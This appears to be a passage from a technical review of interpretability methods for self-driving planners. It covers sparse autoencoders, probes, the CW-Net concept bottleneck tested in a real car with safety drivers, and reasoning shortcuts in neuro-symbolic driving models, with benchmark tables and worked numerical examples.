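Each direction d belongs to one unit, and z is how active that unit is. Most z values are zero for any one scene. Training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides and needs no concept labels. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs what the planner has computed from the image, whereas the self-explaining networks described earlier had to reconstruct the image itself.

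Suppose the activity is (2, 1, 2) and the autoencoder splits it into 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 0). An engineer finds that the unit with direction (1, 0, 1) responds to cars ahead. Switching that unit off leaves (0, 1, 0). A planner output that adds the first two numbers falls from 3 to 1, so it depended on the unit. An output that uses only the middle number stays at 1, even though the unit was active. A unit can therefore describe the scene correctly without affecting a particular decision.

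In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied this method to two planners that score possible paths and choose the best. One of them, GTRS, has separate outputs for progress, collisions, staying within the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and other criteria. They inserted an autoencoder with 256 units, 64 of them active at a time, just before these outputs. It preserved 99.5 percent of the variation in the planner's activity.

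The units were named by looking at the scenes that activated them most, grouping units that were active together and mapping which pixels contributed. Several units responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and color. Another responded to yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene where the planner chose to go straight, this unit was highly active but counted against going straight.

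Motzkus and Bernhard warn that some units have no clear meaning and that the pixel maps can mislead. A unit that responds to weather or lighting does not correspond to any particular place in the picture, and the structure of GTRS's image network can produce bright patches in the center that are unrelated to the unit. The names given to the units were not independently tested.

In the stronger test, which measures dependence, the researchers replaced a unit's activity with its average and measured how much each output changed. Units for a car ahead affected every output, including the one for traffic lights. A close car often means a junction or red light is nearby, so the planner had probably learned the association from its data. An engineer would want to know this, because the car ahead may have stopped for another reason.

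Switching off three units changed how the planner drove on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded trips. Higher scores are better:

| Score | All units on | Three units off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The original planner, without any autoencoder, scored 0.524 overall. The edited planner scored higher by driving more cautiously and making less progress. This shows that the three units mattered, but it is weak evidence about named concepts, because Motzkus and Bernhard chose the units for their effects on the outputs. One had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two were closely correlated with it.

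The overall score also depends on which autoencoder is used. Two others of the same type scored 0.418 and 0.552 with all their units on, although both preserved more than 98 percent of the variation. Switching off other sets of three units would help show how unusual the gain of 0.096 is.

### Testing names with edited images and scene descriptions

Besides collecting scenes that activate a unit, researchers can change one thing in a scene and see whether the unit responds. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) used an image-editing model to turn green lights red and to add stop signs or pedestrians, while keeping the car's past motion and route instruction the same. In one example, turning a green light red sharply changed the activations of a few units, and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop.

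They then increased the activity of individual units and tested whether the planner braked more. The effect matched the direction suggested by the image edits in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent by chance, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.172. Many units that responded to a red light or a pedestrian therefore had little effect on braking. The planner only proposed paths for recorded scenes, so the edits never changed what happened next on the road.

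Clusters of units also matched the route instruction (straight, left or right) in 98.3 percent of scenes, which is less impressive because the planner receives that instruction as an input. The image alone accounted for 14.3 percent of the variation in the units across scenes, and its interactions with the instruction and past motion accounted for another 18.5 percent.

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, built a common test for such units from 300 images. Each image has a structured description of its roads, vehicles and traffic lights, including relations such as which car is ahead or in the same lane. They chose the best unit for each type of object on one set of drives and tested it on another, which is a fairer check than picking convincing examples afterwards. But the descriptions came mostly from maps and perception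 software, and the test measures "semantic agreement, not causal relevance". To test causal relevance, they changed selected units in simulation and prevented collisions in two scenes. They had picked these scenes from the data used to fit the method, so the result shows that such a correction is possible, but not how often it would work.

### Looking for a concept chosen in advance

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a quantity, such as where a neighboring car will be in one second, then trains a linear formula to predict it from the planner's internal activity. Unlike with a sparse autoencoder, the researcher doesn't have to guess a name for the concept afterwards, but the probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for.

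In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of three driving models to predict the positions of other vehicles one to four seconds ahead. The models take vehicle positions and a map as input instead of camera images. The researchers divided the surroundings into 64 squares, and the probes predicted which square a vehicle would occupy. They trained another probe on the raw input for comparison, because a car's future position is partly predictable from its current position. The models' internal activity gave better predictions than the raw input, mainly for simple movements such as driving straight.

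The information often came too late to be useful. In simulated collisions of two of the models, one trained to imitate human drivers and one trained by trial and error, the signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last ten steps before impact, or about one second. Results for the trial-and-error model are less certain because it had few collisions.

In another test, Jeon and colleagues removed other vehicles from the scene. The models left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. They had apparently learned to use other traffic as a cue for where to drive. More training data reduced the problem.

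A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so the researchers changed a model's internal activity to move its prediction for one vehicle to a different square. In some scenes they made the vehicle appear to be on a collision course, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction. The car's own plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error model and 40 of 64 for the third, so the plans often depended on the prediction. The researchers read those plans with a second probe, so the counts cover changes in the models' internal plans, not in how the cars then drove.

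### Turning extracted parts into a bottleneck

Sparse autoencoders and probes leave the planner unchanged, so much of each decision can still depend on things nobody has named. De Santis and colleagues instead use an autoencoder to build a new concept bottleneck. They first split the features of a trained image classifier into units. For each unit, the language model GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it and ten that don't, and proposes a name. They treat this name as "only a hypothesis", so they do not use the autoencoder's units as the bottleneck.

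GPT-4.1 then checks up to 1,000 images, half of which activate the unit, and marks whether each one contains the named concept. These labels train a new concept layer, and a linear layer predicts the answer from the concept layer's outputs. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts.

MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* describes the model as using only five concepts for each prediction. More exactly, the five largest contributions make up at least 95 percent of the total on average. Under this limit, the shares of correct answers were:

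| Images | Black box | Concept model |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% |

The concept model beat earlier bottlenecks under the same limit, but not the black boxes, as De Santis acknowledges in the MIT News article.

The model's answer depends on the new concept layer by design. In one case, the model mistook a harmless skin lesion for a cancer because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the answer. It is less certain that the concepts' names describe what the layer encodes. When the researchers replaced the bird concepts with random words, accuracy fell clearly when the model was limited to five concepts but hardly at all with ten or more, because information leakage then makes the words almost irrelevant. GPT-4.1 produced both the training labels and the test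 labels, so a good score on the concepts shows that the layer learned GPT-4.1's judgments, which may be wrong.

De Santis and colleagues did not test the method on driving, where its naming step could lose important detail. In GTRS, two of the units for a car ahead responded to the same car at different moments, and others differed in how far away the car had to be for them to respond. If a language model named them all "car ahead", the method would merge them into one concept and lose the information about distance.

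## Can a concept layer be added to a planner that drives a real car, and does it help the person at the wheel?

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional added a concept layer to an existing planner and tested the result in a real car. They published the system, called CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), in *Nature* on September 2, 2026, with Eoin Kenny as lead author. While the planner works out where the car should go, a display shows the person in the driver's seat the values of concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".

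The researchers want to correct the driver's mental model, meaning the driver's idea of why the car behaves as it does and what it will do next. For example, a safety driver who knows that the planner doesn't respond to cyclists will brake for one rather than wait for the car to stop.

### How the planner scores trajectories

CW-Net's planner is a modified version of DriveIRL, which drove a car autonomously in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) explain that separate perception software detects cars, cyclists and pedestrians. DriveIRL receives the type, position and speed of each, along with a detailed map and the car's route, but no camera images.

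A hand-written program first generates candidate trajectories along the route, ranging from a hard brake to a moderate acceleration. DriveIRL usually has 50 to 150 candidates, and CW-Net's planner scores 146. In DriveIRL, a safety filter then removes any trajectory that could end in a collision under simple assumptions about what other road users will do. A neural network scores the remaining candidates, and the car follows the highest-scoring one.

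The network bases its scores on features such as the number of seconds before a collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead and how abruptly the car would speed up or slow down. In older planners, engineers set the importance of each feature by hand, and a change that improved one behavior often spoiled another. DriveIRL instead learns a scoring rule from recordings of a skilled human driver, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Training converts the scores into probabilities:

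P(trajectory) = exp(score) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all candidates)

The loss is high when the trajectory that the human took has a low probability:

driving loss = −(1 − P)² × ln P

Suppose three candidate trajectories have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the human took the first, the loss is only 0.05. If the human took the third, the loss is 1.99, and training raises that trajectory's score. The factor (1 − P)² reduces the influence of scenes that the planner already handles well.

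### What CW-Net changes

CW-Net replaces the network's last layer, which produces the scores, with a classifier and a new scoring layer. The classifier predicts concepts from the planner's internal features, and the new scoring layer receives only the classifier's output.

Original planner: scene and candidate trajectories → features → scores

CW-Net: scene and candidate trajectories → features → concepts → scores

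The result is a concept bottleneck built on a planner that already drives. All the earlier layers stay frozen, meaning they keep the values they learned before the concepts were added.

The researchers trained the two new parts jointly, using a driving loss that penalizes wrong choices of trajectory and a concept loss that penalizes wrong predictions about the scene. According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they designed CW-Net to mimic existing planners' decisions so that the concepts would not make the car drive worse. As in other jointly trained bottlenecks, the driving loss can shift a concept's value away from its label.

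CW-Net's first set of concepts matched the eight tags that Phan-Minh and colleagues had used to sort their recordings, such as "stopped", "intersection" and "close". The published version was trained on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. People could not have labelled that many by hand, so most of the labels probably came from software and contain its mistakes.

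Because the earlier layers are frozen, the classifier can detect only what the planner's features already contain. If those features are the same with and without a cyclist on the road, the classifier cannot tell the two scenes apart, however much labelled data it is trained on.

### Driving and concept scores in simulation

The researchers compared CW-Net with leading planners on nuPlan, a large benchmark made from recorded drives. Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the senior authors, puts the difference in driving ability at less than 1 percent (Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*). This is good evidence that the concept layer did little harm to ordinary driving, but weaker evidence about rare situations. A planner that chose a much worse trajectory in one scene out of 500 would have almost the same average score, even though safety drivers are there to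 handle such scenes.

The concepts themselves were much less accurate. An earlier version of the paper gives an average accuracy of 54 percent, a precision of 23 percent, a recall of 77 percent and an F1 score of 0.31. The classifier almost never recognized cyclists. An invented concept that is present in 164 of 1,000 scenes shows what such averages mean in practice:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
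|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "yes" | 126 | 422 |
| Classifier answers "no" | 38 | 414 |

The classifier finds 126 of the 164 cases, a recall of 77 percent. But it also marks the concept as present in 422 scenes where it is absent, so only 23 percent of its positive predictions are correct. It classifies 540 scenes correctly, fewer than the 836 that a classifier would get right by always marking the concept as absent.

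These answers are still better than guesses. In the example, the classifier outputs "yes" in 77 percent of the scenes with the concept and in about 50 percent of those without it. Random answers have a precision equal to the concept's frequency, so a precision of 23 percent is more impressive for a rare concept than for a common one. In the DriveIRL data, the tag "close" applies to 6.2 percent of scenes, "intersection" to 15.5 percent and "stopped" to 29.4 percent. A precision of 23 percent would be respectable for "close" but worse than guessing for "stopped". The display also shows probabilities, so a driver can distinguish 0.55 from 0.95, although both count as "yes" in these figures.

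MIT AeroAstro says the large training set is why the concepts are accurate in a wide range of settings. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures, unless the classifier improved a great deal before publication. The published paper's supplementary results still contain classification errors, according to The Rundown's newsletter report, *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

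### Three cases on the road

Before the planner could drive a real car, the researchers had to connect it to the car's controls and safety systems. They used *Lab2Car*, a program that Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) developed at Motional for testing experimental planners. Lab2Car takes a planner's rough trajectory, adds limits based on the road edges and other road users, and computes a smooth trajectory within those limits.

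Such a program can make a bad planner look good. Heim and colleagues tested another learned planner in 1,602 simulated scenarios. There were 57 front collisions per 1,000 scenarios when Lab2Car followed the planner's trajectories without regard to obstacles, and 8 when it applied limits for obstacles. On a test track, a safety driver had to take over twice when Lab2Car ignored moving obstacles, because the planner failed to stop for the vehicle ahead. With the limits on, the driver never had to take over to prevent a collision. Someone watching only the car's movements could not have told whether the planner or the correction had made it stop.

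The CW-Net researchers describe three situations in which a safety driver misunderstood the planner and the concepts pointed to a different explanation. They used an early, experimental planner that Tomov says had "notable gaps". In each case, the useful check is a counterfactual test, which changes one thing to see whether the outcome changes.

In one case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped.

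This test rules out the cone as a necessary cause of the stop, so the driver's explanation was wrong. It does not establish that the imagined vehicle was the cause, because something else at that spot, such as a feature of the map, could have both led the planner to stop and raised the concept's value. A more direct test would keep the scene the same, set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and check whether the planner drives on. Tomov attributes the false detection to the planner's training data and says that the concept layer's explanation helped the researchers resolve the problem.

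In another case, the car consistently stopped for a cyclist, so the safety driver thought the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the value of the "close to cyclist" concept stayed low, and the driver became more cautious after noticing this. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen trajectories that would have led to a collision and that a backup braking system had stopped the car.

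According to The Rundown, the perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to use information about cyclists. A display of detected objects would have shown the cyclist and might have strengthened the driver's false belief. The concept display was more useful because it came from the planner, the part that wasn't using information about the cyclist. The planned trajectories also showed what the car would have done without its backup system, so nobody had to risk a collision to find out.

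This case also contradicts Tomov's statement about CW-Net that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The concepts can explain the planner's choice, but other systems can override that choice. A person who took Tomov's description literally would have searched the display for the concept that caused the stop, when no concept had caused it.

The remaining case involved parked cars. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers used a variant of CW-Net whose concepts ran beside the planner without feeding into its decision. Such concepts can help a driver form a better hypothesis, but, like a parallel explanation head, they don't affect the trajectory, so the only way to test the explanation is to change the scene, for example by moving the parked cars. The case is therefore evidence that readable concepts can help a driver, but not that a bottleneck is necessary.

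### Are the explanations faithful?

MIT AeroAstro quotes Kenny as saying that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions". In the main design, this is true of the concept values, because the scoring layer has no other input. It is less certain that the concept names describe what those values contain.

The simulation results give a reason for doubt, because the concept labels are often wrong and yet the car drives almost as well as with other planners. The scoring layer must be getting useful information that the labels do not describe. One likely source is the exact value behind each label. Suppose driving on always scores 0, and braking scores 10 times the value of "approaching stopped vehicle" minus 7. Braking then scores −1 in a scene where the value is 0.6 and 2 in a scene where it is 0.9, so the planner drives on in the first and brakes in the second, although the label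 is "yes" in both. The difference between 0.6 and 0.9 might reflect the classifier's confidence, but it might also reflect the car's speed or the distance to the vehicle.

The planner needs information about how soon a collision could happen. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed the time to a possible collision from DriveIRL's features, its collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.055. None of the eight original tags gives this time. A bottleneck made from those tags could preserve good driving only if its values included some information about time or distance, or if other parts of the system prevented the collisions.

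Scoring 146 candidate trajectories raises a similar problem. A concept such as "intersection" describes the scene, which is the same for every trajectory. If the scoring layer received the same concept values and applied the same weights each time, every trajectory would get the same score. So either the values or the weights must differ between trajectories. If the values differ, the value for "intersection" has to contain something about the trajectory. If only the weights differ, a few values have to summarize everything about the scene that affects the choice. Eight yes-or-no answers allow only 256 combinations, and a car behind a slow truck could easily have the same combination as a car behind a fast one.

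Information leakage of this kind is common in concept bottlenecks, and an engineer could measure how much CW-Net depends on it. Rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 before the scoring layer would remove the differences in size. If driving became much worse, the planner had been relying on those differences. Training a second version with shuffled concept labels would show how well the car could drive when the concept names meant nothing.

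The researchers argue that a wrong concept label can reveal a fault in the planner, because the classifier works from the planner's own frozen features. In their view, a driver needs to know how the planner represents the road, even if that representation is wrong. A classifier that correctly reported every cyclist would therefore have been misleading in the cyclist case, because the planner was ignoring them.

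The argument is convincing for the cyclist, where the researchers could check the planner's configuration and planned trajectories, but it can't account for most of the errors. If the planner responded every time the classifier falsely detected a stopped vehicle, it would brake constantly on empty roads and its driving scores would fall. The scores hardly changed, so many false detections must have had little effect on the chosen trajectory. Some concepts, such as "intersection", may call for no particular action, but the objection holds for any concept that should make the car brake.

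A low value is also ambiguous. The classifier in the earlier version almost never recognized cyclists, so "close to cyclist" would have been low near almost any cyclist. The planner's features may have lacked the information, or the classifier may have had too few examples to learn to find it. In the second case, the planner might still respond to cyclists through another concept's value. A driver who sees a low value has good reason to be careful, but only an engineer with access to the planner can find out which explanation is correct.

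CW-Net's explanations are also about the modified planner, not the original one. The new scoring layer learned to reproduce good driving decisions, but it may do so on a different basis from the layer it replaced. If Motional tested with CW-Net and then returned to the original planner, an explanation from the tests might no longer apply.

### Do the explanations help people predict the car?

The road cases are persuasive examples, but the researchers selected them and they involve very few drivers, so the team also ran studies online. In the earlier version of the paper, 120 people rated how much they agreed with a wrong account of the car's behavior on a 7-point scale. Average agreement was 3.37 with explanations and 5.46 without them. The scale's midpoint is 4, so the explanations shifted the average from moderate agreement to slight disagreement. Many participants probably remained unsure.

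The Rundown describes two online studies in the published version. One had 9 experts from Motional and 30 people without expertise. The other analyzed data from 99 participants and compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. This comparison is useful because any extra information about a car might help people anticipate its movements. The researchers reported that the concepts improved predictions, including in surprising situations.

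The larger study used recordings from public roads, where a person was driving the car, so the concepts on the display cannot have caused the car's movements. The study can show that concepts help people anticipate events on the road, but it can't confirm that the explanations are faithful. Even a parallel explanation head might have given the same benefit. The studies also don't show whether CW-Net reduces crashes, since an online participant can make a good prediction without having to act on it in time.

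Other experiments support the idea that concepts help people notice a model's mistakes. In the email study by Bogani and colleagues, when the model's answer was wrong, participants who saw only that answer were right 55 percent of the time, while those who also saw the model's concepts were right 68 percent of the time. As in the cyclist case, the concepts gave people a reason to doubt an answer they might otherwise have accepted.

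The overall benefit was smaller. In the sparrow study, participants were right 73 percent of the time without help, 79 percent with the model's answer alone and 82 percent when they could also see the concepts. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Bogani and colleagues also found signs that participants who changed concept values rated the model's ability lower. A lower rating may be appropriate when the model is poor, but could also lead people to reject good decisions.

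Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested the effect of wrong explanations on 232 people. Participants watched videos of a simulated self-driving car that always drove correctly, and only the explanation changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, one explanation gave the wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." A worse one also named the wrong action, such as merging right.

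| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car, out of 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, out of 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving, out of 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

A wrong reason lowered confidence in the car's driving by 1.48 points, although the driving was identical. This could be a serious problem for CW-Net, whose concepts are often wrong. Lower confidence was justified in the cyclist case, where the planner had a real fault, but it would not be if the planner had chosen a sensible trajectory and the classifier had merely misnamed the reason. The driver sees a strange concept in both cases and has no quick way to tell them apart. If most strange concepts are harmless, drivers may also learn to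 ignore the display, even when it indicates a real fault.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, found a related effect among 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. Specific explanations named the objects the car had detected, which exposed mistakes that vague explanations hid, such as a van classified as a bus. Participants became more anxious when specific explanations revealed many errors, even though some such errors make no difference to the driving. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that passengers may be better off without details that engineers and remote operators need.

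A safety driver has to detect faults, so learning from CW-Net that the planner has falsely detected a vehicle may make them more alert and help them prevent a collision. An anxious robotaxi passenger gains little from the same information because they usually can't do anything about the fault. The best evidence for CW-Net concerns the safety driver and the engineers who study the recordings later.

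For passengers, a simpler display may be enough. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations in vehicles on the road, using mixed reality to show them in the passenger's view. Showing what the car had perceived improved passengers' sense of safety, trust and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental effort, even when the display gave no reasons for the car's actions. But trust is a poor measure of whether a display helps a safety driver. In the CW-Net cyclist case, showing what the car had perceived would probably have increased the driver's trust in a planner that was about to hit the cyclist.

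The person at the wheel also has to read the display while watching the road. The Rundown reports that CW-Net's developers regard it as a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of situations with one type of planner, and that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. The developers say a production version would have to avoid distracting the driver. Kim and colleagues propose using an estimate of traffic risk to show explanations only when the situation is dangerous. That would reduce the amount to read, but it could also hide some of the faults that CW-Net is meant to expose. When the car stopped for a vehicle that did not exist, the road ahead was empty, so a display that turned on only in dangerous traffic might have stayed blank.

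## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

CW-Net drove almost as well as other planners, although its concept labels were often wrong. People name the concept units in a network, but training can give a unit a different meaning from its name. In a reasoning shortcut, a model gets the actions right using concepts that mean something other than intended. For example, its "red light" unit may respond to pedestrians. In information leakage, the unit responds to red lights, but its exact value also carries information that the name does not cover.

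### Pedestrians as red lights

Researchers have studied reasoning shortcuts mainly in neuro-symbolic models. Like concept bottlenecks, these models predict concepts from an image, but they then derive the action from logical rules written by people. Most learn from action labels alone because concept labels are expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) simplifies BDD-OIA to three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) and the single rule that the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian.

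The model below outputs "red light" for every pedestrian. The table leaves out the green light, which does not affect the rule.

| Scene | Correct concepts | Model's concepts | Model's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | go |
| Red light | red light | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Both | red light, pedestrian | red light | stop |

All four actions are correct, so the action labels provide no error for training to correct. Using probabilities doesn't help either. DeepProbLog, a widely used neuro-symbolic system, adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations that require a stop. If "red light" has a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, and swapping the two values gives the same result.

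The same symmetry could hide a mistake in the dataset. BDD-OIA's implausible counts for "rider" and "car" may mean somebody mixed up the two names. A rule that requires a stop for either would still give the right action.

### Counting the wrong assignments

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count such solutions. An assignment α maps each true combination of concepts, g, to the combination that the model outputs. The rule β maps a combination to an action. An assignment fits the training labels if

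β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

Three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations. Two of them contain neither a red light nor a pedestrian, so the car may go, and the other six require a stop. The model can map each of the two "go" combinations to either of the two, and each of the six "stop" combinations to any of the six, without changing an action:

2² × 6⁶ = 4 × 46,656 = 186,624

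Only one of these 186,624 assignments is correct. All of them fit even when the training data includes every combination, so more images of the same kind would not reduce the number. Gaps in the data increase it. For example, if no training image showed a pedestrian at a red light, the model could map those two combinations to anything, and 331,776 assignments would fit.

A more cautious traffic rule can also increase the number of concept assignments that fit. In one version of the example, the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Of the eight possible combinations, one means "go" and seven mean "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 assignments fit.

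The count assumes that the network is flexible enough to learn any assignment, that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the action. It also includes every assignment that training could find, whether or not it does. Marconato and colleagues tested what training does find on two tasks, deciding whether three bits contain an odd number of ones and adding two handwritten digits. The training data for both tasks covered every combination. For each of three neuro-symbolic methods, they kept training models until 30 gave nearly perfect answers. All 30 models of every method had learned a shortcut on the bits, and between 83 and 100 percent had on the digits.

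### How much each remedy could rule out

The same count shows what different remedies could achieve in the three-concept example. Each row adds one restriction to the original rule.

| Added restriction | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 186,624 |
| Correct actions under an ambulance rule as well | 4,096 |
| Labels for "pedestrian" | 4,096 |
| Different combinations must stay different | 1,440 |
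| Labels for "pedestrian" and "red light" | 256 |
| Each concept may depend only on its own true value | 4 |
| Labels for all three concepts | 1 |

The ambulance rule lets the vehicle pass a red light in an emergency, as long as nobody is on the road. In an emergency, a model that outputs "red light" for a pedestrian would drive on, so training on both rules would penalize it. All 4,096 remaining assignments recognize pedestrians correctly, which is why labelling pedestrians gives the same number. In an experiment with digits, one method recognized almost none of them when it learned only to predict their sum. Training it to predict their product as well raised its F1 score for the digits to 0.998. This remedy needs no concept labels, but somebody has to find a second task that depends on the same concepts and label its answers.

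A reconstruction loss encourages the model to encode different combinations of concepts differently, because it could not reconstruct the image if it encoded a pedestrian and a red light the same way. The loss still permits the model to swap the two concepts consistently, labelling pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. It also works less well on complex images.

Requiring each predicted concept to depend only on that concept's true value is almost as strong a restriction as full labelling. Only the green-light concept can still be wrong, because the rule never uses it. In the experiments with bits and digits, this restriction eliminated shortcuts completely. It was easy to impose there because each digit came in its own picture, which the network could process separately, but a street image shows the red light and the pedestrian together. Giving each concept its own small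 network doesn't separate them, since each network still receives the whole scene.

### Action and concept scores on BDD-OIA

Marconato and colleagues also trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA with all 21 concepts. Their rules included "red light, stop sign or obstacle means stop" and "stop means do not move forward". They trained each version ten times and reported these averages:

| Model | Concept labels in training | Mean F1, actions | Mean F1, concepts |
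|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | no | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy term | no | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | yes | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| DeepProbLog with both | yes | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Concept labels only, rules applied afterwards | yes | 0.648 | 0.603 |
| CBM-AUC | yes | 0.708 | 0.621 |

Without concept labels, DeepProbLog predicted the actions well but the concepts badly. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was, much as the invented model maps three different scenes to "red light". Adding concept labels raised the concept score by 0.211 and lowered the action score by 0.032.

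The entropy term needs no labels. It rewards the model for predicting "yes" and "no" equally often for each concept across the dataset, which discourages it from using only a few concepts. The improvement of 0.087 came with no loss of action accuracy, but the term assumes that each concept applies to about half of the images, which is wrong for most driving concepts. For example, "No lane on the left" applies to fewer than 1 percent of them.

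CBM-AUC has the highest concept score and an action score close to the best, but its actions can also depend on its unlabelled concepts.

The concept scores are comparable only within the table. Sawada and Nakamura reported a concept score of 0.342 for CBM-AUC, while the table gives 0.621, so the two papers probably compute F1 differently. Marconato and colleagues may have averaged the scores for "yes" and "no" answers. If so, a model that always answered "no" would score about 0.47, which is higher than DeepProbLog's score without concept labels.

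Even with concept labels, the model failed on the concepts for turning left. In many images where a left turn was permitted, the annotators had labelled the concepts that would justify the turn "absent", and the model learned to do the same. The labels also mark only reasons for the action, so a model scores lower when it correctly detects a pedestrian who is irrelevant to that action.

### A synthetic street with a new rule

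Real photographs make it hard to test what happens when the traffic rules change. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* therefore introduced SDD-OIA, a synthetic counterpart to BDD-OIA, as part of a collection of tests called rsbench. Its generator starts with an action, selects concepts that lead to it, and renders a three-dimensional traffic scene that shows them. This way, researchers know exactly which concepts each image contains and can decide which combinations appear in training.

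Five models were tested under the normal rules, then under the ambulance rule. Logic Tensor Networks, another kind of neuro-symbolic model, treat truth as a matter of degree.

| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions, ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Black box | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
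| Model using CLIP features | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Only the concept bottleneck had concept labels, about 700 examples covering nine of the concepts. It had the best concept score and the worst action score. The researchers attribute the low action score to its final layer, a single weighted sum that may be too simple for these traffic rules.

Every model did worse under the ambulance rule, as one would expect if the concepts were confused. But models with better concept scores didn't always transfer better. The model that used CLIP features, from the image-and-text network described earlier, had the lowest concept score but handled the new rule best. The comparison is uneven because neither that model nor the black box has a concept layer, so the researchers had to extract their concepts after training, using a method that adds its own errors.

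The researchers also measured collapse, the share of concept combinations that a model never outputs. The hypothetical model that labels pedestrians as red lights outputs only two of the four combinations in its table, so its collapse is 0.5. On SDD-OIA, DeepProbLog had a collapse of 0.86 and the concept bottleneck had 0.68. A high value is a useful warning, but a model that swaps two concepts completely would have a collapse of zero.

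Rsbench also contains a program that counts shortcuts before anyone trains a model. An engineer could use it to compare two sets of rules, or to find which missing scenes would most reduce the count if added. It does not work on BDD-OIA, whose concepts do not always determine the permitted actions.

### Anchoring concepts with 126 labelled images

Labelling all 21 concepts in BDD-OIA's 16,082 training images takes 337,722 yes-or-no answers. *Right for the Right Reasons* tries to manage with 126 images, or 2,646 answers. Its method turns each labelled image into a list of features and averages the lists for each concept value. The average is a prototype, and the model classifies a new image by its distance from the prototypes:

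probability of a value = exp(−squared distance to its prototype) ÷ (sum of the same quantity over all possible values)

If an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "pedestrian" and 3 from the one for "no pedestrian", the probability of "pedestrian" is e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88. During training, the action labels can still move the image's features, but the pull toward each prototype depends on how close the features already are. This makes it harder for the rules alone to cause the model to label a pedestrian as a red light.

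On a digit task designed to cause shortcuts, one labelled image per digit raised DeepProbLog's F1 for the digits from 0.04 to 0.96. The results on street images were much weaker:

| DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA | Labelled images | F1, actions | F1, concepts | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.08 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Labels added to the training loss | 126 | 0.46–0.53 | 0.07–0.11 | 0.51–0.70 |
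| Prototypes | 126 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

The ranges cover two versions of the network. Prototypes doubled the concept score to 0.16, which is still very low, and the action score fell by almost a third. This trade-off is not yet acceptable for a driving model. The paper reports the improvements in concepts and collapse in its main text, but the loss in action accuracy only in an appendix.

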